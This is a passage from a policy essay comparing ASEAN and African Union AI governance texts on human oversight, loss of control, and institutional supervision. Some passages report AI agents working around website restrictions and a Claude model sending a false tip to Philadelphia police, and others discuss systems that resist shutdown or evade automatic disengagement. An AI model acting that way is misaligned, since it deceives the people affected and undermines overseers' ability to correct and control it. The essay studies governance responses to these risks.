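This matters most for harms that are unlikely but severe. Suppose a bank lets an AI system move money between accounts, and the system works properly almost all the time but could one day empty thousands of them. The system is high-risk under the definition. But ASEAN generally advises keeping a human in the loop when both the severity and probability of harm are high, so the bank could reasonably conclude that nobody needs to approve each transfer. Loss of control would also be a low-probability, high-severity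 harm, at least for anyone who thinks it improbable but disastrous.

The deployer makes all these judgements itself. ASEAN asks it to keep its assessments on file and to record how the system and its users behave, whatever the level of human involvement, so that it can answer an audit or a complaint. Those records would be useful to a regulator, but because the guide is voluntary, it cannot oblige a deployer to hand them over.

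### The three loops

ASEAN gives an example of each of its three levels of human involvement. A doctor whose AI system predicts medical conditions is in the loop, because the doctor still makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment. The driver of a car in "full self-driving" mode is over the loop and must keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, ready to take over. When a shopping site recommends products, the human is out of the loop, and the system carries out its decisions "without the option of human override".

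That last definition sounds more alarming than it needs to. It covers individual decisions and doesn't settle whether the deployer must keep the power to withdraw the system. A shop cannot approve every recommendation before a customer sees it, for example, but it can still take the recommender off its site. ASEAN could easily have added a requirement that deployers keep this power.

A human in the loop has to understand what influenced the system's output well enough to judge whether it is accurate, fair and safe, and should take the time to do so. ASEAN warns about automation bias, or "rubber stamping risk", in which the system is right so often that the reviewer approves its output out of habit and misses the occasional error. Human review is therefore likely to be weakest for the most accurate systems, which deployers will also trust with more important decisions.

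In this warning, one of its best passages, the Guide recognises that a process can include a person and still have no real oversight. But the warning relies on the reviewer's diligence and sets no limit on how many cases one person should handle.

The method very probably comes from Singapore. The second edition of Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published on 21 January 2020, also grades systems by probability and severity of harm and has the same three levels of human involvement. ASEAN cites it in a footnote as an example of existing work on AI governance but does not credit it for the method. The Guide names UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's ethics guidelines among the works that informed its drafting, but it also refers readers to Singaporean guidance on job redesign, a Singaporean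 testing framework and a certificate from the Singapore Computer Society.

If the method does come from Singapore, its gaps are weaker evidence of what Southeast Asian governments think of AI risk. Singapore wrote its framework nearly three years before ChatGPT, as advice to companies about systems that score and recommend. Its drafters would have had little reason to consider systems that resist correction, whatever they thought about development.

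ASEAN uses two organisations to illustrate how to choose a level of human involvement. The accounting firm EY sorts its models into high, medium and low risk and sets the monitoring and human oversight for each tier. Singapore's National AI Office advises government teams that build products on large language models, and it treats public-facing products as riskier than internal ones. For public-facing products, the measures listed are tests against hostile inputs, red teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses), bug bounties and limits on how many queries a user can send. These measures are sensible, but none of them requires a person to review the system's output before it reaches the user.

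Another rule from the same office is closer to human control. Product teams need approval from a central working group before they test a product with outside users and again before they release it to everyone, but not for internal experiments.

### Where control appears among the principles

"Human-centricity", one of the Guide's seven principles, is about benefiting people, and a system could meet its aims even if nobody could correct it. ASEAN wants AI systems to promote well-being and to avoid "dark patterns", meaning designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. It also wants companies to assess the effect on jobs before they deploy AI at scale.

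The principle on accountability and integrity applies "human accountability and control" to the design, development and deployment of AI. The advice that follows is mostly about who answers for the results. Deployers are accountable for their systems' decisions, and should set clear reporting lines and at least document and correct errors. Most of this happens after harm has occurred. In the earlier example of the benefit ministry, officials could accept full responsibility for withheld payments even if no caseworker had the authority to release them.

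ASEAN's principle on security and safety comes closest to giving people the power to stop an AI system. It calls for precautions so that, when a system makes unsafe decisions, people can intervene or the system can "safely disengage itself". The example is again a self-driving car, whose driver should be able to return to manual driving easily at any time. The advice on planning a system also includes safe disengagement.

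The "or" in that principle is a weakness. Automatic disengagement works for failures the designers foresaw, such as a car slowing down when a sensor fails. It does not work when the system wrongly classifies its own behaviour as safe, and it is even less reliable if the system has learned to pursue a goal its makers did not intend, because the safeguard then depends on the system it is supposed to restrain. A person with a separate switch would be a better safeguard in both cases. ASEAN does not require one here, although a deployer could read the principle as requiring one.

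For institutional oversight, the Guide mainly suggests bodies inside the company, such as an ethics board with members from fields like law, philosophy and technology. It also suggests a route for sending riskier systems to a higher authority for review. Smaller firms may find a board too onerous and can manage the risks in other ways. In one case study, a management committee at the Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate, must vet all AI-related processes and decisions. The committee consists largely of the group's own officers, including its chief operations officer and chief marketing officer. They may be good at catching a faulty model, but people outside the company have little reason to see the committee as independent supervision.

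The Guide's five main recommendations to national governments are to train workers, support start-ups, invest in research, raise public awareness and promote tools that help businesses follow the Guide. None is to supervise deployers, which is some of the better evidence that ASEAN put development first.

Evidence that ASEAN put sovereignty first is harder to find. ASEAN wants AI frameworks to work together across borders, which if anything limits how far each state can set its own terms. It does ask companies to respect local norms, noting that some products or topics may be acceptable in one country but not in another. This request for tact gives governments no new way to refuse or change a system.

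### When review is not "operationally feasible"

ASEAN also allows deployers to consider whether it is "operationally feasible or meaningful" for a human to take part in a decision. According to the Guide, a human in the loop would be unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. Both examples are fair, since nobody can approve a trade in a fraction of a second. But ASEAN also lists damage to markets among the factors that make harm severe. A trading system can therefore both need the strictest control and be exempt from it, and the passage does not specify what should replace the human reviewer.

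Organizations could also come to judge feasibility by cost. A person could review every loan application, for example, but many banks would rather not pay for it. ASEAN gives creditworthiness as an example of a prediction that can perpetuate discrimination, and a wrong refusal can harm someone's livelihood. A bank that followed the Guide would probably rate a lending model as high risk and put a human in the loop.

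This example uses invented figures. A bank receives 100,000 loan applications a month, a careful review takes five minutes, and a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month.

| Arrangement | Applications read | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every application for five minutes | 100,000 | 8,333 | 52 |
| Read every application for one minute | 100,000 | 1,667 | 10 |
| Read only the 4% that the model flags, for five minutes | 4,000 | 333 | 2 |
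| Read the flagged 4% and a random 1,000 of the rest, for five minutes | 5,000 | 417 | 2.6 |

By reviewing only the flagged applications, the bank avoids paying about fifty people. It also leaves 96,000 applicants a month with no human review, although it can truthfully tell a regulator that people review the difficult cases. The value of that review depends on which applications the model flags. If it flags the ones it is unsure about, nobody checks the ones where it is confident and wrong. If one in a hundred of the unflagged decisions is wrong, 960 applicants a month get the wrong answer, and the bank doesn't find out unless they complain.

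Spending one minute on every application is arguably worse, because it looks like full review. The bank's records would show human approval for all 100,000 decisions, but ten people would have made them at sixty an hour each, a pace that encourages the rubber-stamping ASEAN warns about.

Reviewing a random sample is the cheapest improvement and would take about half of one reviewer's time. At the same error rate, it would turn up around ten mistakes a month, enough to show the bank that the model has a problem and roughly how big it is. It wouldn't identify the other 950 people affected, who would need a way to appeal. ASEAN touches on appeals by listing people's ability to "obtain recourse" among the factors that deployers may consider.

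The same fifty salaries also cost much less in Phnom Penh than in Singapore, so a bank in a poorer country might be able to afford full review where a bank in a richer country would call it unfeasible. Close oversight is therefore not necessarily limited to rich countries. In a poorer country, reviewers may be easier to find than the tools for sampling and testing a model.

### The generative AI guide

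ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* on 17 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Ministers adopted Expanded Guide of AI Governance and Ethics*. This supplement to the 2024 Guide is for regional policymakers. The 2024 Guide's definitions and practices still apply unless the supplement provides otherwise, so the three levels of human involvement also apply to chatbots and image generators.

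The supplement repeats the call for human accountability and control, and adds that control can shift between developers, deployers and users. A generative AI product may combine a model from one company, servers from another and an application from a third. ASEAN suggests borrowing from cloud computing, where contracts divide duties between the provider and the customer. Developers, regulators and others would meet to agree on how to share responsibility, which might lead to a voluntary framework. This is the right problem to work on, because the benefit ministry in the earlier example could stop sending claims to the rented model but could not repair it. A contract that said who must fix a faulty update, and how fast, would help more than another principle.

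Section 2.2, "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", covers loss of control. ASEAN reports a concern that AI could become fully autonomous and independent of human constraint, and says experts disagree on whether and when this could happen. It reports "broad consensus" that current technology could not pose such risks. It also describes misalignment as a longer-term risk that self-improving AI agents, working without human oversight, will pursue goals in a way that harms people.

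Abungu and colleagues asked for regional policies that pay special attention to the risks of highly capable AI, and ASEAN is no longer silent on loss of control. The ministers adopted a text that names the danger and describes it fairly, but they postponed acting on it. The supplement's opening summary also describes such risks as not widespread in ASEAN "at this time".

ASEAN's description of misalignment is narrower than the one Abungu and colleagues use. An AI system can learn to exploit gaps in its training without improving itself, and ASEAN's description might not cover an agent that evades a restriction to finish an assigned task. A policymaker who relied on section 2.2 could classify such misbehaviour as an ordinary malfunction.

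The judgement about current technology also dates from early 2025, nearly two years ago. Since then, as the previous section described, Claude models have worked around restrictions on real websites. Those models did not become independent of human constraint, so ASEAN's sentence may still be true if "such risks" means full autonomy. But it has become a poor reason to wait, because in the 2026 incidents systems acted against human intentions well before they became impossible to stop, and people noticed at least one incident late.

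In section 3.8 of the supplement, on safety and alignment research, ASEAN accepts that many effects of generative AI are poorly understood and that experts are still debating how to guarantee a system's behaviour. It proposes to bring researchers together and help identify regional research priorities. It also proposes to connect the national AI safety institutes that some member states have created, both with one another and with international discussions. The section does not set a budget, establish an ASEAN research programme or ask developers to show that people can shut their systems down.

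I think this is modest but defensible, because few laboratories in the region can study whether an advanced model resists shutdown, and sharing results takes few resources. Its weakness is that nothing in section 3.8 would cause ASEAN to revisit section 2.2. The section could have named an event, such as a certain kind of incident or test result, that would move controllability from future consideration to present policy.

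The section on incident reporting may prove more useful for keeping control of AI, although it doesn't mention the subject. ASEAN proposes a common understanding of what counts as an AI incident and how organisations should track and report it, with requirements that could vary with severity. Such reporting would help people notice misbehaving agents as well as faulty chatbots. However, the proposal is only one of the supplement's "areas for ASEAN to explore". The testing section is similarly open-ended, and its suggested regional benchmarks focus on languages, cultures and values.

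ASEAN follows up on misuse more firmly than on controllability. In the section on security, it recommends guidelines that take account of frontier risks such as AI-written phishing and code. ASEAN was evidently willing to plan for a frontier risk it thought was close, which suggests that it postponed controllability because it thought that risk was distant. If so, new evidence could change its position.

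### The roadmap and the safety network

ASEAN's next text, the *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (2025-2030)* from early 2025, sets out actions that governments at different levels of readiness can take to put ASEAN's principles into practice. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) funded it through the American contractor DAI, which makes it a little harder to read ASEAN's texts as assertions of sovereignty.

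ASEAN (2025) identifies eight priorities for the region: improving governments' AI skills, supporting start-ups, extending digital infrastructure, involving communities, building data-sharing platforms, widening dialogue on AI governance, collaborating more across borders and staying active in global forums. Human oversight is not one of them, though officials with better AI skills could do more of it.

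The roadmap's four sets of national actions roughly follow the four components of the 2024 Guide. The Guide's second component was about determining the level of human involvement, but the roadmap replaces it with "Skills & Knowledge for Responsible, AI-Augmented Decision-Making". The headline actions in this set include building AI skills, improving data literacy, protecting at-risk groups and speeding up the adoption of AI by businesses. Oversight requires skills, since a reviewer who can't interpret a model's output can only approve it, but the same training also helps companies that want to use more AI with fewer reviewers.

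Other recommended actions come closer to institutional oversight. Countries at an early stage should name a national AI body and build mechanisms for monitoring risk. Those further along should give that body more power to coordinate government work, though coordinating ministries is different from inspecting companies.

The introduction to ASEAN's roadmap reports that responsible AI initiatives in the region tend to rank below policies that help profit-driven projects attract venture capital, and that people still largely see AI as a way to cut costs. This is stronger evidence than the slogans that development comes first, because it concerns what governments do and appears in a document that recommends otherwise. However, it is an observation by the consultants who prepared the roadmap, and the introduction gives no figures for it.

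ASEAN's leaders then agreed to set up a regional AI safety network, in the *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network*, dated 26 October 2025, at a summit in Kuala Lumpur (ASEAN, 2025). The declaration's first recital expresses both an interest in AI's "significant potential" and the aim of mitigating its risks. According to the summary in CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network is voluntary and non-binding and respects members' sovereignty.

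The ASEAN AI Safety Network's planned work is mostly cooperation. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) lists best practices, training, research and partnerships with industry and other countries. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia* adds regulatory preparedness and "safeguard measures". None of these tasks involves supervising a company or ordering anyone to stop an AI system, so the network would support its members' institutional oversight but provide none itself.

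The network could still matter for loss of control, because the research-sharing in section 3.8 could happen there. Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* reports that the network will promote safety research and follow both guides and the roadmap. If it follows the generative AI guide closely, it will also treat controllability as a matter for later. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported in January that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur.

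### Agents and the texts of 2026

The 2024 method is harder to apply to AI agents than to lending models, because an agent can take many actions for each instruction. The Guide briefly mentions agents in its advice on planning a system, where it suggests that a team ask which actions "the AI agent" will perform autonomously. That is the right question, but the grid and the loops classify a whole system at once. An agent that books travel might search for flights, pay for them and email the traveller's employer, and a sensible deployer would want a person to approve the payment but perhaps not the search.

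ASEAN officials have since become more worried about AI agents. In August 2025, seven months after the ministers adopted the generative AI guide, Kao told a summit in Malaysia that agents raise serious ethical and safety concerns when they operate without human oversight. ASEAN's *Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026), which the secretary-general gave in July, links the safety network to the "rising urgency" of a humanity-centric approach to AI. It again describes the 2024 Guide as a balance between economic advantages and risks.

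Singapore has gone further with a framework for AI agents, which its digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA wrote this one too, and it is also non-binding. Its four parts cover assessing risks, keeping humans accountable, technical controls and the responsibilities of end users, according to FutureCIO's *ASEAN leaders convene to operationalise Singapore's new Model AI Governance Framework*. The "leaders" in that headline are from Microsoft and the security company Armor, and they met at a Microsoft event, so the article is not evidence that ASEAN's governments have taken up the framework.

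ASEAN does not appear to have its own guide on agents yet, and its regional texts of early 2026 mostly build on earlier work. At their January meeting in Hanoi, the digital ministers noted the progress of ASEAN's working group on AI governance, which ASEAN (2026) describes as building on both guides. In ASEAN's *Ha Noi Digital Declaration* (2026), they adopted a digital masterplan for 2026 to 2030 and described the community they wanted as "inclusive, trusted, and innovative". ASEAN and Japan's *Joint Statement on Promoting Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals more directly with safety and also refers to both guides in its preamble.

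The economic plans were more specific. Superamanian (2026), a May presentation in *ASEAN AI Strategy*, listed a leaders' declaration on AI-powered growth for small businesses as one of the year's priority economic deliverables, with productivity and revenue among its objectives. Singapore's deputy prime minister told Cepeda in November that the first projects under the binding digital agreement could be payment systems, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. Governments naturally start with the projects that businesses have asked for, but this leaves oversight of AI to the voluntary texts.

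Singapore will have a large influence on what comes next. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, IMDA has chaired the working group, which ASEAN set up in March 2024 on the Guide's recommendation. Since January 2025 the group has led all of ASEAN's AI initiatives, including those on safety and regulation. Singapore will also chair ASEAN in 2027. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, chose deeper integration and wider partnerships as the theme.

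Teo set out the plans for AI in June, and Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reported that helping more businesses use AI would be a major priority for Singapore as chair. Singapore also plans to invest more in shared language models and governance toolkits and to align the region's approaches to AI governance. Teo warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", since most countries cannot realistically own every layer from chips to applications, and said a country should aim to govern AI effectively and make its own choices about technology partners. This is close to national control as defined earlier, but it does not require owning the factories, and it makes oversight part of sovereignty. Teo was giving a minister's speech, however, and Singapore can achieve this version of sovereignty more easily than Laos because it already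 has the institutions and the bargaining power.

The digital ministers meet next in Brunei in January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026). ASEAN called its 2024 Guide a "living document" to be reviewed periodically, so the ministers could revise it without negotiating a new text. The most useful change for agents would be to apply the grid to each type of action and require human approval for actions that rarely go wrong but would be disastrous if they did.

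## Human control in African Union texts

Unlike ASEAN's Guide, the African Union's strategy gives companies no method for deciding how closely people should watch an AI system. It mentions human control once, in a summary of a resolution by the AU's human rights commission. Otherwise it leaves supervision to institutions, including independent regulators, public registers and a board that would vet large AI projects before they are built.

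### Eight principles, with "Local First" at the top

The African Union lists eight guiding principles, none of which is human oversight: Local First, people-centred AI, human rights and dignity, peace and prosperity, inclusion and diversity, ethics and transparency, cooperation and integration, and skills and public education. Under Local First, Africans should build and use AI primarily to solve African problems such as food security and climate change, and should treat the growth of local talent as "paramount". The principle on people-centred AI repeats part of this word for word, so two of the eight are largely about development.

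Despite its name, Local First mostly concerns what AI is used for, rather than national control over it. A government could largely meet it while depending on one foreign supplier, for example if the supplier's system helped farmers through droughts. The principle on cooperation is closer to national control, since it aims for African countries that can "self-manage their data and AI". A passage on investment is also closer, since it asks for mainly African money to secure "sovereign AI capabilities". But the document also recommends partnerships with private companies to gain access to advanced technology, and it gives no advice on how to leave a supplier or refuse an update.

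The AU's drafters certainly knew of human oversight. UNESCO staff sat on the task force that guided their work, and the strategy repeatedly refers governments to UNESCO tools such as the Ethical Impact Assessment, which helps project teams judge the effects of an AI system. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics includes a principle called "human oversight and determination", but the drafters' summary of its ten principles lists "human autonomy" and omits oversight. UNESCO's involvement does not explain the omission, because the Santiago ministers also had its support and kept human supervision in their list. Haste might explain it, since the AU's drafters did most of their work in about four months.

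The omission matters most in the sector chapters, where AI would affect individual people. The drafters think AI could help governments with "safety net payments to citizens", tax collection and policing. They recommend training civil servants, making procurement friendlier to innovation and starting with small experiments, but they do not discuss who would check a decision to refuse a payment.

On health, the drafters treat reliance on algorithms for patient care as an ethical issue and propose raising awareness and sharing experience. Elsewhere they mention the approval of AI medical devices as a gap that regulators may need to fill. They are firmer on education, where they want national and institutional "pre-emptive validation mechanisms" to check AI systems before schools use them. They also favour regulatory sandboxes, in which start-ups test products under relaxed rules within a limited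 area or period, and regulators monitor them closely where necessary. A time limit is a modest form of the power to stop a system, because the trial ends unless someone extends it.

A lawyer could argue that the strategy's principle on human rights includes human control. The principle commits AI systems in Africa to the rights in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the AU's main human rights treaty, and in the charter's "subsidiary instruments". The body that interprets the charter has taken a position on human control. However, an official who read only the strategy's eight principles would have no reason to think that they included human control.

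### Resolution 473

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR), whose eleven members hear complaints of human rights violations, is separate from the AU Commission, which prepared the AU's AI strategy. The ACHPR's *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (February 2021), usually called Resolution 473, appeals to states to ensure that AI technologies with "far reaching consequences for humans" remain under "meaningful human control". It describes this as an emerging norm that should be codified as a human rights principle.

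The word "meaningful" rules out some of the arrangements that weaken decision oversight in practice. For example, a caseworker who confirms two hundred scores a day without opening a file makes decisions but has hardly any control over them. "Remain" covers the system's whole working life, so it seems to include the power to stop the system as well as review of single decisions. The commissioners didn't define either word, and they limited the appeal to technologies with far-reaching consequences. A government could dispute whether a given system has such consequences.

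The AU's strategy, published three years later, says the resolution calls on member states to maintain human control over AI. This summary omits the word "meaningful", which weakens the demand, and the limit to far-reaching consequences, which broadens it. It appears in a survey of earlier African initiatives, between a development bank's review of new technologies and a blueprint by Smart Africa, an alliance of African states. None of the strategy's recommendations includes the demand.

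The commissioners' wording is broad enough to cover loss of control, since a system that evades shutdown is not under meaningful human control. They probably did not have such a system in mind, though, because their examples were weapons and commercial algorithms. In the preamble they expressed concern about autonomous systems outside meaningful human control and, in the same clause, about the algorithms of Google, Amazon and Facebook. They also recalled the ACHPR's earlier comment on weapons that select human targets, from which they took the phrase "meaningful human control". The norm would still apply to an AI system that resists its operators, whereas the strategy's principles would not.

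Resolution 473 is also evidence that a demand for human control need not compete with a demand for sovereignty. In the second of the resolution's seven paragraphs, the ACHPR urged states to make imported AI fit African needs and to correct a "global epistemic injustice" by taking African values seriously. The sixth contains the appeal on human control. In the paragraphs between them, the ACHPR asked for decisions that the people affected can easily understand, comprehensive laws and a regional regulatory framework. The AU's later strategy meets this last request only in part, with plans for model legislation that member states can adapt.

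Like the strategy, the resolution is non-binding. Its most practical result was meant to be a study that the commissioners ordered in the final paragraph to help them develop guidelines and norms.

### The unfinished study

The resolution set no deadline, and the study took years. Two commissioners, Solomon Ayele Dersso and Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, led it, according to *Have your say* from the Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria. The ACHPR circulated early versions before workshops in Nairobi in May 2024 and Kigali in September 2024. The AU's ministers approved the strategy in July, between the two workshops, so its drafters may have left human control for the rights commission to define. An ACHPR contributor also helped with the strategy. Even so, the drafters didn't include a sentence tying the strategy to the coming study, which would have kept the subject open.

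The ACHPR published the draft for comment on 8 April 2025. In its announcement, it warned of major risks to privacy, equality and free expression if states fail to provide meaningful human control and inclusive governance, according to Biometric Update's *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa*. The draft recommended an African framework convention on AI and human rights, partly modelled on the Council of Europe's. A convention would be the most direct way to codify the norm from Resolution 473 and would bind the states that ratified it.

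The fullest criticism of the draft is in *Comments and Input*, by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) and four African organisations. They objected that the draft recommends borrowing from the Council of Europe's convention without assessing it. They also said the draft does not closely examine whether existing African laws already address AI's risks, or whether amending or enforcing those laws would work better than a new one. They pointed out that the ACHPR cannot adopt a convention, so it should concentrate on steps it can take itself.

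The AU's record supports the objection that a binding convention on AI would be slow to take effect. The AU adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection in 2014, but it did not enter into force until June 2023. At the same pace, a convention on AI adopted in 2027 would take effect in 2036. Model laws and guidelines would be weaker, but governments could use them much sooner.

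ICNL also asked for a call on governments to stop using facial recognition and similar tools until they have comprehensive safeguards against abuse. Such a moratorium would extend the power to stop a single system to a whole class of systems. It would do more for a Ugandan protester than a general principle would, but it depends on the police and ministries that bought the cameras to carry it out.

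It is unclear whether the commissioners have adopted the AI study. None of the communiqués from the five sessions between October 2025 (ACHPR, *Final communiqué of the 85th ordinary session*, 2025) and July 2026 (ACHPR, 2026) lists it among the documents the commissioners considered. They either adopted it in the middle of 2025, within months of asking for comments, or had still not adopted it by the end of July 2026. The second seems more likely, given how much rewriting the comments called for.

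Meanwhile, the commissioners have turned to AI's effects on information. The Press Council of South Africa's *African Commission Resolutions on public interest content, information integrity welcomed* reports that they passed two resolutions on technology companies in 2025. One concerns guidelines to help states monitor companies' duty to maintain information integrity through independent fact-checking, and the other public interest content on platforms. The commissioners reviewed draft guidelines on both subjects in July 2026. Wanyama (2026) reports that a further resolution, on elections, names AI among the emerging risks to electoral integrity. These harms are real, as Kenya's 2022 elections showed, but they arise because people use AI to mislead others. Human control has remained more explicit in the ACHPR's work on military AI, where Dersso (2025), in *Submission of the African Commission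 on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point*, included the responsibility to exercise it in a closing list of legal standards.

Even a codified principle would rely on the ACHPR's ordinary tools. One aim of the draft study was to find out how the complaints procedure and the reports that states must file could help with AI. According to the ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026), only seven of the charter's 54 states were up to date with their reports in May 2026, while 18 had more than three overdue and six had never filed one. The complaints procedure is open to people whose governments fail them, but in July 2026 the commissioners admitted only one of the nine complaints they considered on admissibility, the stage at which they decide whether they can hear a case. A household whose benefits an AI system wrongly withheld would need a remedy in its own country.

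### Oversight by institutions

The strategy's strongest material on supervision is its proposal for national institutions and public registers of AI systems. The institutions would be independent of those they oversee, and would supervise the use of AI, enforce standards "as they emerge" and give people redress. The registers, which the strategy calls transparency registers, would list the systems in use, the people they may affect, any incidents and how to complain. The strategy's other bodies mostly advise or do research.

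| Body or tool | Task | Place in the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board on AI | Research on governance and training for policymakers | Named for 2025 to 2026 |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | Analyse digital, political and infrastructure risks | Centres of this kind named for 2025 to 2026 |
| Independent national institutions | Supervise use, enforce standards, give redress | No date of their own |
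| Public registers | List systems, people affected, incidents and complaint routes | No date of their own |
| Regional ethics board | Review plans for novel, large-scale AI systems | No date of its own |
| Yearly conference on AI safety and security | Training, cooperation and exchange of experience | No first date |

The bodies that can investigate a particular system have no dates of their own, although the first phase is supposed to begin every activity in some form. The advisory board and the research centres understandably come first, because they can be set up without new laws. The first phase could therefore go to plan without giving people any new place to complain.

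With a register and an independent regulator, the household in the benefit example could find out that an AI model had scored its claim, see whether other people had reported the same fault, and take the case to someone outside the ministry. This would answer much of Orembo's complaint about automated welfare with no route of appeal. It would also make up for some of the strategy's omission of decision oversight, since a ministry that expects appeals has a reason to check its decisions.

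But it works after the harm is done, and slowly if the regulator has a backlog. The text includes no power to suspend a system during an investigation, so the model could go on withholding payments from the rest of the district. A government could add that power to its own law in a sentence. The phrase "as they emerge" leaves another gap, because a regulator without standards has nothing specific to enforce. A register of systems in use would also miss an AI agent run from abroad that interferes with a local website, as happened to the police in Philadelphia.

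National human rights institutions are one candidate to staff these bodies, but ICNL says they have not actively monitored digital rights, even on older issues such as internet access and online privacy. In October 2025, the ACHPR noted that 30 of its 38 affiliated institutions had at least one overdue activity report. Data protection authorities may be a better place to start. They already receive complaints about automated systems and can inspect the data behind them, and the African Union reports that the number of African countries with a data protection law has more than doubled in ten years.

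### An ethics board for systems not yet built

The strategy's most unusual proposal is an independent regional ethics board, which would review applications from AI research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with the potential to affect African societies significantly. The board would resemble the ethics committees whose approval medical researchers in most countries need before they enrol patients.

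The proposal is a single bullet point. The strategy does not specify who would sit on the board, who would fund it, whether it could refuse an application or what would happen to a group that didn't apply. It also leaves "large-scale" undefined. Since the strategy creates no legal duties, the board as proposed could only advise people who came to it voluntarily.

The board would have little reach in any case. African countries have fewer than 2% of the world's large data centres, and the groups that build the largest models work elsewhere. A company in California has no reason to submit its plans to a board in Africa. The applicants would more likely be African universities and start-ups, which build smaller systems and whose projects are already short of money. A carelessly designed board could therefore burden the local developers that Local First is supposed to help, without affecting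 foreign ones.

The board would gain more influence from funding and government contracts than from the bullet point describing it. The AU plans a regional fund for responsible AI, and donors could require the board's approval before they pay for a project. The strategy also proposes standards for government purchases of AI systems. If enough governments refused to buy a large model that the board had not examined, its developer would have a reason to cooperate, wherever it was based. Companies would consider the size of the market they could lose, so the threat would be much stronger from many countries together than from one.

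Another difficulty is that a board may review a project too early to see some of its dangers. Reviewers can judge most of a medical trial's dangers from its plan, but some of a large AI model's most worrying behaviour appears only during training, or later when developers connect it to tools and let it act. A board that saw only the plan would miss an agent's tendency to work around restrictions. The board could review the project again before release, but the strategy doesn't include this step.

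Even so, the board is the provision in the strategy that comes closest to dealing with loss of control. It would act while developers are still planning a system, which is when Abungu and colleagues want governments to step in. The strategy's test is a system's effect on African societies. That test would cover a system that nobody could stop, so the board could consider loss of control without any change to its remit, if its members chose to.

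### Safety as protection from attackers

Enwereazu read the AU's technical standards as an effort to keep hostile people away from AI systems, and the chapter on safety supports this reading. The African Union explains there that AI is safe and secure when "non-authorised and maleficent actors" cannot get access, no data leaks, and operators find and contain any breaches quickly. This is a definition of security, and the Claude model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police would meet it, since nobody had broken into the model and no data had leaked.

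Most of the dangers the drafters go on to name are things people do with AI, such as disinformation, hate speech, fraud, illegal surveillance, sexual abuse images and violence against women. The drafters took their three groups of threats (digital, political and physical) from a British government paper on generative AI. That paper is an annex to a longer discussion paper on advanced AI, which has a section on loss of control. The drafters had no duty to read past the annex, but material on loss of control was available when they left the subject out.

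Two passages cover risks other than attack and misuse. The first, on physical threats, covers generative AI in critical infrastructure and military systems, where a malfunction could be as dangerous as an attack. The second describes how a complex AI system might wrongly predict a conflict, leading each side to raise its guard in response to the other until the prediction comes true. In that scenario people trust the system too much, and an official with the authority and confidence to overrule it could break the cycle. The drafters concluded that the subject needs more research but did not call for such an official.

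An earlier chapter lists ten main risks of AI in Africa, covering the environment, bias, privacy, gender inequality, lost jobs, the AI divide, intellectual property, social cohesion, democracy and indigenous knowledge. The entry on democracy warns that foreign AI may undermine national sovereignty. Loss of control is not on the list. Because the strategy runs to 63 pages, this omission suggests low priority, as it would not in the four-page text from Santiago.

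The planned centre of excellence on AI safety and security reflects the same outlook. It would analyse risks in the digital space and risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure, which is a narrower role than Segun and colleagues want for an African AI Safety Institute.

The AU's Continental AI Strategy mentions existential risks once, in its chapter on international cooperation. The AU Commission is to coordinate and lead Africa's part in global debates about AI governance and the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The strategy doesn't explain what these risks are, and the actions it lists are diplomatic: workshops to agree on common positions, training for delegates and a portal that lists important events. ASEAN's 2025 supplement describes how a misaligned system might cause harm, though it leaves the problem for later.

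The strategy already contains some of the means. It calls for African-led research on the long-term risks of AI to African societies "and their futures", supported by fellowships and research chairs. It also plans a yearly conference on AI safety and security, covering different emerging themes. A session on systems that people cannot stop would cost almost nothing, and its findings could give the delegates a position to argue for. As written, the strategy puts the research, the conference and the diplomacy in separate chapters and assigns nobody to connect them.

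### The timetable to 2030

The AU planned to prepare for the strategy in 2024 and then carry it out in two phases. The first, from 2025 to 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training. A review follows in 2027, and the second phase, with the core projects, starts in 2028. The objectives are due by 2030.

National strategies are the easiest part of the first phase to track. The strategy's annex lists six countries with stand-alone AI strategies in 2024. Iluobe and Selvan read thirteen national documents for their 2026 essay, including looser policy frameworks. Governments seem to be writing the plans the AU asked for, but about half of the thirteen documents scored low on safety.

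Funding is also going to building AI before overseeing it. In April 2025, governments at a summit in Kigali issued the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, best known for its proposed $60 billion fund. A fund of that size could do more for oversight than another set of principles if its managers paid only for systems that appear on a public register and have passed an independent review.

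The 2027 review could correct some of this without renegotiating the strategy, because one of its stated purposes is to refine the indicators that measure progress. The AU plans a readiness index and a public dashboard, and governments tend to work towards what such tools measure. If the tools cover only start-ups and data centres, governments will keep postponing oversight. The index and dashboard could also include the share of government AI systems on a public register, the number of complaints filed and how long each regulator took to answer.

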